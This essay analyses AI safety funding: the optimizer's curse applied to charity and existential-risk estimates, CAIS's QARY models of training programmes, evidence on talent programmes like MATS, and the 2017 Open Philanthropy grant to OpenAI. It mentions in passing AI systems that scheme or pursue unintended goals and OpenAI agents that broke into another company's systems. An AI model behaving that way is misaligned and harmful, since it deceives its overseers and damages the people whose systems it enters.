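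James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page quotes, an analyst separately estimates the value of three options that are all really worth zero. The errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so each estimate is unbiased. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is below zero only if all three are, and that happens one time in eight. The highest estimate is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations.

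Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first without a lucky error. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The paper originally gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

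### Unreliable estimates win more often

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates the curse for a donor choosing among 30 charities. The true number of lives each charity saves per million dollars comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the estimate adds an error with a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest estimate typically saved about 50 fewer lives per million dollars than the donor expected, an overstatement of about 25%. It was still the best of the 30 slightly more than half the time, so choosing it was sensible.

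Then titotal made half of the charities "speculative", with errors four times as large but true values drawn from the same bell curve. A speculative charity now ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and gave to the top-ranked "grounded" one would have saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who gave to the top-ranked charity overall. Real differences between charities account for 80% of the variance in the grounded estimates but only 20% in the speculative ones, so ranking the speculative charities is not much better than choosing at random.

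To correct for overestimation, Smith and Winkler shrink each estimate towards a prior, using the same weighted average that Karnofsky used for charities in 2011. A statistician recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and his co-authors published a similar method a year after Smith and Winkler, in a paper that hardly anyone cited. In the simulation, grounded estimates get a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones 0.2. The donor then picks a grounded charity 90% of the time and chooses correctly between the two kinds 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

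The speculative charities do badly because their true values vary no more than those of the grounded ones. The weight depends on the ratio of the true spread to the error. If the speculative charities had a true spread of 400 and an error of 200, their weight would also be 0.8, and the best-looking one would deserve the money. Supporters of alignment research could believe that their field is like this, with many projects that achieve nothing and a few that help prevent a catastrophe. The simulation can't show whether they are right, because its author chose the spreads.

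Donors may also not know which estimates are unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found that the top performer can then be the wrong choice, since an extreme result may show mainly that luck played a large part. The same thing happens with titotal's numbers if the donor sees only the estimate and can't tell the two kinds of charity apart:

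| Estimated lives saved | Chance that the charity is grounded | Lives the donor should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 56 |
| 225 | 30% | 86 |
| 350 | 5% | 80 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 100 |

A charity with an estimate of 350 is a slightly worse bet than one with 225, because it is almost certainly speculative. The effect is small here and disappears at higher estimates, but it would be larger if the unreliable estimates were worse. Repeated selection can have a similar result. In *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance is skill plus noise, and the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall.

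### A hundred threats to humanity

Estimates of existential risk vary far more than estimates of what charities achieve. When a survey asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years, the answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The same blogger then asked what errors of this size would do to a ranking of threats. The model is in titotal (2026), *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, and it has four steps:

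1. Draw 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and very large ones rare but possible. The lowest probability is 1 in 10 million, and a threat ten times as likely to cause extinction is about ten times as rare.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. The logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, and 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth.
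3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate, counting anything above 100% as 100%.
4. Repeat several thousand times and compare the winner's estimate with its true probability.

The top-ranked threat typically had an estimated chance of about 1% of wiping out humanity, when its true probability was around one in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

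titotal compares the estimates from that run with the list that the philosopher Toby Ord published in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. For the next century, Ord put existential risk at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. The man-made threats on the list do look like the model's output. But this is weak evidence for the model, because titotal deliberately set the lowest probability so that the top estimates would be a few per cent.

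Ord's list also mixes threats that people understand well with more speculative ones. In a version of the model where the well-understood half had errors of one order of magnitude and the speculative half had errors of two, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, though the well-understood one was actually four times as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, which is smaller than that 175-fold gap. So titotal argues that Ord could consistently conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat if he considered the AI estimate much less reliable. Whether he should depends on how uncertain he thinks each estimate is.

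### Checking the factor of 60,000

The post's formula doesn't match its description of the power law. In the text, the density of threats at probability x is proportional to 1/x^α, with α = 2. To draw threats from that density, a program needs

P = x_min × (1 − u)^(−1/(α − 1))

where x_min is the lowest probability and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The post prints −1/α as the exponent instead, which would make the density fall as 1/x³. The code appears to follow the text. titotal mentions that setting α to 1 causes a division by zero, which happens only with α − 1. In the example run, the worst of the 100 threats is also over 100 times as dangerous as the mildest, while the printed formula would typically give a ratio of about 12. The post later switches conventions again, and describes tests at 1.5 and 4 as 0.5 and 3. None of this changes the conclusion, since the printed formula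 would give an overstatement of roughly 80,000.

The errors are a bigger problem. titotal describes the evaluator's analysis as unbiased and attributes the overstatement purely to the optimizer's curse. The error has a median of 1, so half of the estimates are too high and half too low. But the upward errors raise the average by far more than the downward errors lower it. The mean error is

10^(2² × ln 10 / 2) = 10^4.6

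or about 40,000. Rounding impossible estimates down to 100% lowers this to about 6,000. So someone who picked a single threat out of a hat would still overstate it thousands of times over on average, without ranking anything.

Smith and Winkler's estimates were unbiased in the mean, which is the average that matters for expected value. To make the model's errors unbiased in the same way, we would have to divide every estimate by 40,000. The ranking would stay the same, and the top threat would typically look only 1.5 times as dangerous as it is. Real forecasters probably don't make such errors either, since half of their estimates would then be more than 40,000 times too low. The factor of 60,000 fairly describes the effect of ranking in a typical run, but it comes from combining the optimizer's curse with errors that are already extremely lopsided.

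The post also tests how far the result depends on its inputs:

| Change to the model | Typical overstatement of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
| Every estimate also biased downwards 1,000-fold | still at least 10 times |
| Power law with α = 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | over 100 times |
| 1,000 threats, α = 4 and errors of 3 orders of magnitude | about 1 trillion times |

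The size of the errors matters most: each extra order of magnitude of error multiplies the overstatement by about 100. The overstatement can disappear when several inputs change together, for example with ten threats, smaller errors, a very wide range of true risks and a strong bias towards optimism. It can also shrink or disappear when a single input moves far outside the tested range, for example if evaluators underestimate the average threat by a factor of a million or more.

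A commenter, dan.pandori, thought the result came entirely from the choice of parameters. In the example run of the original model, the true probabilities span about two orders of magnitude and the estimates span more than ten, so nearly all the variation in the estimates is error. He thought the probabilities of real threats vary much more than the model's true probabilities, though he admitted he had little basis for assuming smaller errors. In reply, titotal gave the run in the table's fourth row, where the true risks in one example spanned seven orders of magnitude and the typical overstatement was still more than a hundredfold.

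That reply leaves the lowest probability at 1 in 10 million. In the original model, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 100 does. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that this rules out dangerous threats by assumption. titotal says correctly that changing the lowest probability barely affects the factor of 60,000, but it does affect which sizes of error are compatible with published estimates. If the lowest probability were 1 in 10,000 and a typical error were a factor of three, the top estimate would be about 3%, much as before, but that threat's true probability would be about 0.7%, making the estimate about four times too high. A published list of estimates can't show which version is closer to the truth.

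### How AI came to the top

The curse also depends on people having ranked threats, and they may have started worrying about AI for other reasons. Ord lists about ten threats, but titotal argues that more were compared, because researchers have considered and dismissed many other ideas, such as self-replicating nanomachines, and a different error could have put one of those at the top. In titotal's view, the curse also affects people who have only estimated the risk from AI, because they were asked about AI after others had ranked it highly and may share the beliefs that produced the original error.

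titotal offers a history of how this could have happened. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat and expected it by 2015. A few years later he had settled on AI. He and Nick Bostrom influenced the effective altruism movement, which became the most influential group working on existential risk. titotal suggests that an early overestimate spread through this community. That would explain why different groups now rank the same few threats highest, whereas independent errors should have led each group to a different top threat.

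Jack_S found this implausible because it would mean that researchers with quite different backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics, had adopted a mistaken view through social influence and not because the arguments convinced them. He thought several people had identified the risk independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it.

A new, independent estimate would help to decide between these accounts. In titotal's model, someone making an independent error would estimate a threat with a true probability of one in a million at 1% or more only about 2% of the time. Two such people would both do so about once in 2,000 attempts. So if even a few forecasters reached high estimates independently, the curse would be a poor explanation. The AI researchers in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite gave a median of 5%, but many of them had probably heard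 the same arguments as everyone else, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

Shared errors can also make the curse weaker. Someone who underestimates how well humanity responds to emergencies will overstate every threat on the list, but the ranking won't change. titotal left such correlations out of the model and expects including them would reduce the overstatement. Errors that affect only AI, such as a wrong belief about how quickly it will improve, don't weaken the curse, even if every forecaster makes them.

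Disagreement between experts is a poor measure of how wrong their estimates are. titotal used it to set the size of the error in the model, but noted that the true error could be larger, since experts who all make the same mistake agree with each other. The error could also be smaller, because several experts' estimates can be combined. If 25 experts each made independent errors of two orders of magnitude, averaging the logarithms of their estimates would reduce the error to 0.4 orders of magnitude. The model's top threat would then look a little over twice as dangerous as it is. The errors of real experts are neither fully shared nor fully independent. Discussion doesn't seem to bring experts' estimates closer together. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters had financial incentives to persuade each other about such risks, but few changed their minds.

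### Whether newer evidence removes the error

Evaluators usually reduce the optimizer's curse by re-examining the option with the highest estimate. If a charity ranked first because of a mistake, a second study will probably give a lower figure. GiveWell believes that its scrutiny of health charities already reduces the curse somewhat. titotal found no similar adjustment in estimates of existential risk, and doubted that debate could replace it, since no experiment tests the probability of extinction.

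Jack_S replied that the second look has already happened for AI. He mentioned research on whether AI could help people engineer a pandemic, the hacking abilities of current systems, and signs that some of them scheme or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Some of this evidence does test the early estimates. In 2009, an estimate like Salamon's could have been far too high because machines might never become so capable. If AI had then stalled, the estimate should have fallen a long way. But AI kept advancing, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

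These results are evidence about the early steps in the argument, which are whether powerful AI will arrive and whether developers can reliably control it. An estimate that was too high mainly because of those steps therefore needs less correction now than in 2009. The assumption that a loss of control would kill everyone has hardly been tested, so estimates that rely on it could still contain a large error.

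### Choosing when the top estimate is too high

Even an enormous overstatement doesn't always change what a donor should do. MaxReith, another commenter, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess at the greatest danger. When reliability differs, a threat with a lower but better-grounded estimate can be the better choice. Others suggested spreading money across several threats, in case the top-ranked one is a mistake. A commenter called simon replied that this doesn't follow from the curse alone. Diversifying helps if returns diminish as more people work on the same threat, which is a separate but common assumption.

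The overstatement matters more when a donor compares AI safety with something outside the ranking. 80,000 Hours' older figures, with a 10% risk and $1 billion of existing spending, imply a cost of about $87 per life. If the 10% were four times too high, the cost would be about $350. If it were 60,000 times too high, the cost would be about $5.2 million. That is roughly a thousand times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life, but still below the $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to save one.

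Choosing between those corrections requires a prior, and the commenters disagreed about where to get one. Jim Buhler accepted that a new health programme is probably about as good as the average one, so a spectacular estimate for it deserves little trust. He saw no reason to expect the same of work on existential risk, which he thought could well be among the best or the worst uses of money. Beckstead had made a similar objection to Karnofsky in 2011. The commenter simon thought it was often easier to form a prior about whether an intervention succeeds than about extinction, and that donors should estimate the two together because their money buys a change in the risk. In his view, allowing for doubts about whether the work succeeds brought the value of many long-term causes close to zero, though he accepted that others would disagree.

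## The Center for AI Safety's estimates for its training and outreach programmes

Much of the money donors give to AI safety pays to bring people into the field. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published cost-effectiveness models of seven such programmes, including several of its own, in two posts, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students, had the lowest estimate, at 4.7 research years per $1 million. A $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had the highest, at 29,000. At those rates, a research year costs about $213,000 through Atlas and $34 through the social.

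The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). The modellers scale all other work relative to this. A professor's year counts as 10 and a PhD student's or engineer's as 0.1. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, gets a relevance of 10 because CAIS considers it ten times as useful as adversarial robustness.

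One person can therefore produce many QARYs in a year. As a baseline, the modellers imagined paying $500,000 for a scientist of ten times average ability to spend a year researching trojans instead of an irrelevant topic. Multiplying ability (10) by relevance (10) gives 100 QARYs, which small deductions for delay and productivity reduce to 84, or about 170 per $1 million.

### From a stipend to a research year

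For each participant, the modellers calculate

QARYs = J × A × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

over the next 60 years. J is the weight given to the person's job and A is their ability. Inside the integral are the share of a full working year spent on research (h), its relevance (r), the person's productivity (p), a discount for later work (d) and the chance that they still work in AI (q). The modellers do this twice, with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit.

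One of the programmes spends $50,000 on research stipends for undergraduates. The modellers first assumed that each student had a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and spending 58 years on topics with a relevance of 1, compared with 0 without the stipend. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. The published total at this stage is 28, which implies about 24 students.

They then replaced the 2% with estimates for each step of a career: seriously pursuing safety research, getting into a top PhD programme and finding a job at a strong institution. This raised the total to 130. Adjusting for ability made almost no difference, because they rated these students as about average, but more realistic figures for relevance raised the total to 900. They then allowed for productivity, people leaving AI and the wait before the research happens, which cut the total to 17.

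| QARYs after each step | Atlas | Undergraduate stipends | NeurIPS social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 130 | 28 | 180 |
| Career prospects and job weights | 350 | 130 | 400 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, delay | 43 | 17 | 150 |
| Cost | $9 million | $50,000 | $5,200 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 | 340 | 29,000 |

The last step matters so much because research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. With that discount alone, a whole career starting now is worth about 4.5 years of research today, and one starting in eight years is worth about 0.75 years. Atlas loses the most because its participants are the youngest. It also costs about $80,000 per participant, compared with about $15 for the social.

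### The assumption behind the $5,200 social

The modellers counted as an attendee anyone who stayed at the social for more than about five minutes, and attendance in the model averages about 310. Many attendees were professors, so the published totals imply an average job weight of about 2.2. The social then raises the relevance of each attendee's research by about 0.05 for the rest of their career:

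310 people × 2.2 × 0.0515 × 60 years ≈ 2,100 QARYs

The final adjustments reduce this to 150, or about half a research year per attendee. Dividing by $5,200 gives 29,000 per $1 million.

A reader who was surprised that a social could achieve so much looked for the source of the 0.05 in the published code. It came mainly from one line, which works out as

(0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) / 400 = 0.0515

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which is equivalent to a one-in-five chance that one of the 400 attendees switches permanently from irrelevant research to research with a relevance of 100. If the chance were one in fifty, the social would produce 15 QARYs instead of 150.

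The modellers estimated that chance rather than measuring it. They asked people with experience of each programme what participants worked on before and after it, and combined the answers with CAIS's own ratings of the topics. In a footnote they admit that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

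Another reader asked where the assumed effects came from. One of the modellers described the method and added that the ranking of the professional programmes hardly depends on these effects, because the assumed effects on relevance differ by a factor of about 2, whereas the cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20. The reader objected that the models turn the practitioners' intuitions into decisions without any explanation of why anyone should share those intuitions. The assumed effects are similar only because the practitioners guessed similar effects, and the ranking would reverse if workshops actually changed 100 times as many careers as socials.

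The comparison with hiring a scientist is more favourable to the social than the critics suggest. The social is so cheap that it would match the baseline's 170 QARYs per $1 million even if the chance of that one switch were only about 1 in 850. But it would be almost impossible to find out whether the social achieves even that. The assumed effect is one extra switch per 2,000 attendees. If 1% of similar researchers would have switched anyway, a study would need over 600,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

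The 29,000 is also an average for a very small budget. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about 190 socials and need about 60,000 attendees, and the modellers say socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. Even in their workshop estimates, the average overstates the return on extra spending. The real workshop cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 QARYs, while a hypothetical $35,000 version would have produced 250. The extra $75,000 therefore bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's published average of 3,300.

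### What the modellers tested

The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and said that most were second-hand and came after only a moment's thought. They wanted the results to support decisions without determining them, and they didn't think a low score necessarily meant a programme was bad. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. The models also leave out Atlas's aims other than safety research.

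Of the inputs the Center varied, relevance matters most. Switching between two plausible views about it can change a programme's result by a factor of about 1,000. Less contentious inputs, such as job prospects and fixed costs, generally changed the results by less than a factor of about three. The social's result was less stable, because only $2,600 of its budget varied with attendance and higher wages could leave no money for attendees.

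The discount rate greatly affects every total but usually has little effect on the ranking. The exception among student programmes is a university group that includes PhD students, who will do their research soon. It ranks first if the discount rate is very high and joint last if it is very low. The modellers justified a 20% rate by arguing that early researchers have more influence on a young field, and thought 30% plausible. They acknowledged that others expect the best safety research to need more advanced models, in which case later work could be worth more. The discount rate doesn't explain the social's lead. The social is already about 22 times as cost-effective as the stipends before the final adjustments, which include the discount, and about 85 times as cost-effective after them.

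### From research years to risk

A QARY measures work, which is an input. If two equally able scientists each spend a year on trojans, and one finds a method that every AI company adopts while the other finds nothing, both years count the same. To estimate how much the research reduces risk, a donor also needs to know how much danger such research removes, whether the companies building the most dangerous systems will use it, and how soon somebody else would have made the same discovery. The ratings in the two posts are all zero or higher, so they don't allow for safety research that speeds up dangerous AI.

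80,000 Hours' older figures can illustrate how QARYs might translate into lives saved. Suppose 1,000 people work on topics with a relevance of 10, producing 10,000 QARYs a year, and that doubling this effort removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people. One more QARY then saves about 1,150 lives in expectation. On these assumptions, Atlas saves a life for about $180, and the social saves one for 3 cents.

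The two prices depend on the relevance rating that the rest of the field deserves. If the typical topic has a relevance of 100, an extra QARY adds a tenth as much to the total effort, and both prices rise tenfold. Even 30 cents a life is hard to believe, and the obvious input to doubt is the one-in-five chance.

### What happened to the participants

Since 2023, training programmes have published more about what their participants go on to do, but very little about what those participants would have done without the programme. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who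 is new to AI safety, estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million.

Published success rates are often high. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70%. These figures don't separate a programme's effect from its choice of participants. Someone able and keen enough to get into a competitive fellowship might well have found such a job without it.

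BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to estimate how many people its 2022 alignment course brought into the field. It found 123 graduates, 37% of the cohort, working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been in the field without the course, and said that it had helped the other 85 to find good opportunities or do better work. BlueDot based the estimate of 20 on its own judgement of survey answers and earlier career plans. If the estimate is right, crediting the course with all 123 would overstate the number of people it brought into the field about sixfold.

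AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates the share of participants who became safety researchers because of the camp. That share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, if none of the survey's non-respondents became researchers because of it. The assessor considered 7.9% more reasonable and expected 5–10% for future camps.

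When a reader mentioned the CAIS models, Arb Research converted this result into QARYs. At $30,000 for each new researcher and 10 QARYs per researcher, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. Arb Research called that similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, its summer course on machine-learning safety. But CAIS's figure for MLSS was 19, while its figure for the undergraduate stipends was 340. The 10 QARYs per researcher was also an assumption. With CAIS's discount, a full career starting today is worth at most about 4.5 QARYs for an average scientist on a topic with a relevance of 1, and about 45 if the relevance is 10.

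MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 researchers with mentors in each round, has surveyed its alumni several times. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines weak and strong claims. MATS also reported that 10% thought the fellowship had brought publication forward by more than six months. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

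In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered another survey. MATS treats the results as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. In its summary, MATS reports that 50–80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but its table gives 83–100% for every cohort, so the definition of such an organisation probably varies. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can lead to research that would not otherwise exist, whereas a stronger CV may just get one good applicant a job ahead of another, although it can also save employers time in choosing.

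### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with those who just missed out. If the two groups were almost equally promising, a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Most of the data already exist, since programmes keep application scores and anyone can look up where a person works. Each design answers a different question:

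| Design | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting alumni with safety jobs | Where participants went | No estimate of what they would have done otherwise |
| Asking alumni | Whether they think the programme changed their career | They can't observe the alternative, and successful alumni reply more often |
| Comparing near-misses | The effect on applicants close to the cutoff | May miss the effect on the strongest applicants |
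| Admitting by lottery | The average effect on everyone in the lottery | Some strong applicants lose their place, and results take years |
| Asking employers about the runner-up | Whether someone equally good would have filled the job | Employers have to guess how the runner-up would have performed |

Near-miss comparisons need large samples. If 60% of the rejected applicants end up in AI safety and the programme raises this to 70%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 350 people in each group. That is almost three full MATS rounds, even if every fellow were near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes.

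Some rejected applicants also get into MATS or another fellowship later, and if many do, the comparison will understate what fellowships do. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 round had applied before. MATS has no single pass mark either. A scoring process chose about 600 applicants, and individual mentors then ranked the people who wanted to work with them.

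A commenter who had rated applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the comparison with near-miss applicants would miss most of the value. They roughly estimated that the best three participants in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and said that no near-miss applicant resembles those three. Replying to a similar concern from another commenter, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the largest difference near the cutoff. Each argument could be right for different people. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. One such case could outweigh many ordinary placements, but his claim is no easier to check than the claims in a survey.

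Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed a lottery because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and doesn't want to waste scarce mentors' time on weaker fellows. He also said that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into safety work faster, which is a reasonable goal. But if a fellow would have entered the field a year later without MATS, the programme adds roughly one year of research, and an estimate that counts the rest of their career is far too high. Thomas-Walters noted that a near-miss study could measure the time to a first job, and that studying past rounds wouldn't require MATS to admit anyone different. ML4Good has since said it aims to publish a comparison group for its next cohort.

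### Whether the field needs more junior researchers

Even a perfect comparison of applicants doesn't account for whom employers would otherwise have hired. If a fellowship helps someone get a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, it changes the fellow's career but may not increase the amount of safety research.

This has become more likely as the field has grown. Weronika Żurek, whom Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The 2025 count for the whole field was about 1,100 people, and 80,000 Hours' looser figure is a few thousand. Unless employers expand very quickly, many graduates will compete for the same jobs. Żurek finds that the field mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build organisations. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads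 and funders, and found that employers were extremely selective and that promising candidates couldn't get in.

The field's growth also affects the discount rate in the CAIS models, which the modellers set at 20% partly because research is more valuable while a field is small. Hilton's estimate for 2022 was 300 people, so reaching 1,100 in 2025 would mean growth of about 54% a year. If the value of a research year falls in proportion to the size of the field, the discount rate should be about 35%. The two counts used different definitions, and growth may slow. But if growth continued at that rate, a career starting in eight years would be worth about 0.07 of a research year today, a tenth of its value with the 20% discount.

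## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the chance of doing harm

Neither the CAIS models nor 80,000 Hours' scores account for the possibility that work could make AI more dangerous. The best-known dispute about this possibility is over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave to OpenAI in 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

OpenAI was then a young non-profit that mostly worked on advancing AI. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years in general support and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

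### The reasons published in 2017

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI approached safety. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations in industry that best combined top researchers, leading research and an explicit aim of building AI that would transform the world. It expected working closely with one of them to increase the amount of safety research and make the subject more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

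According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other grants in the field combined. Open Philanthropy explained that it would invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

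Open Philanthropy didn't say how small the chance was or how large the impact. As a rough calculation, $30 million given to health charities could have saved 6,000 people, at $5,000 a life. With 8 billion lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1.3 million would save as many in expectation. But raising the risk by the same amount would lose as many, so even a very small harmful effect could outweigh all the good the money might have done elsewhere. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI widely might turn out to be dangerous. It didn't discuss whether its own money or endorsement could speed up AI.

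Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also said it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organisations were the leading ones. Advisers who work for an organisation are not well placed to warn that funding it might do harm, though these ties don't show that the decision was wrong.

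### OpenAI after the grant

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left its board in February 2018. OpenAI then listed Karnofsky as one of four directors and said it would spend more on staff and computing power. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, according to *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, an article about Musk's later lawsuit. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

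In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors who dismissed him included Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the board, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

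By May 2026 OpenAI had raised hundreds of billions of dollars and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing at a $1 trillion valuation. Musk had sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, but a jury rejected his claim (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### What would have happened anyway

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, OpenAI had existed for more than a year and already employed Amodei and Christiano. The grant could have affected later events through the money, through Karnofsky's influence on the board, and by encouraging other people to support OpenAI or work there.

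Someone close to the funder, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the money OpenAI would probably have raised its next round sooner. On this view, the grant may have delayed the creation of the for-profit company. Critics replied that OpenAI might have had to accept less money or a worse deal, which would have slowed it down. One of them compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would pay for 30 draws, which together have a 26% chance of success. If it already had $300 million, the grant would raise its chance of success by only 1.3 percentage points.

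The effect of the money depends on how easily OpenAI could have found more. The grant's defender pointed out that the founders had pledged up to $1 billion, but pledges were unreliable. *A Billion-Dollar Myth* reports that Musk pledged $1 billion and contributed about $38 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was almost 80% as large as his total contribution. Altman also testified that some people at OpenAI feared Musk's departure would make fundraising harder. However, Microsoft's 2019 investment was more than 30 times the size of the grant, so any delay from lack of money would probably have been short.

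The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. The person close to the funder said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another commenter recalled a member of Open Philanthropy's staff saying that the seat had led to good changes which she couldn't describe for legal reasons. In July 2023 one supporter thought the grant had paid off because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. But the promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by then. If its computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, as another commenter assumed, that would be about 0.06% of what it would have in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The promise is also weak evidence of Karnofsky's influence, because he had left the board two years before OpenAI made it.

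Hoffman argued in 2017 that the grant benefited OpenAI mainly as an endorsement, because $30 million was too small a sum to matter much to it. If so, asking whether OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere would overlook the grant's largest effect. A supporter of the grant agreed that its main danger was encouraging people from the effective altruism movement to work at OpenAI. The supporter guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but thought most would have worked there without the grant.

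Karnofsky answered the critics on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents, and that without it, a similar company that cared less about the risks would probably have existed. He also said that people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to influence early decisions. People still disagreed about the grant when the board dismissed Altman that November. The next day, one supporter called the grant a good bet but worried that Altman might return and remove the directors most concerned about safety.

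### Adding harm to the estimate

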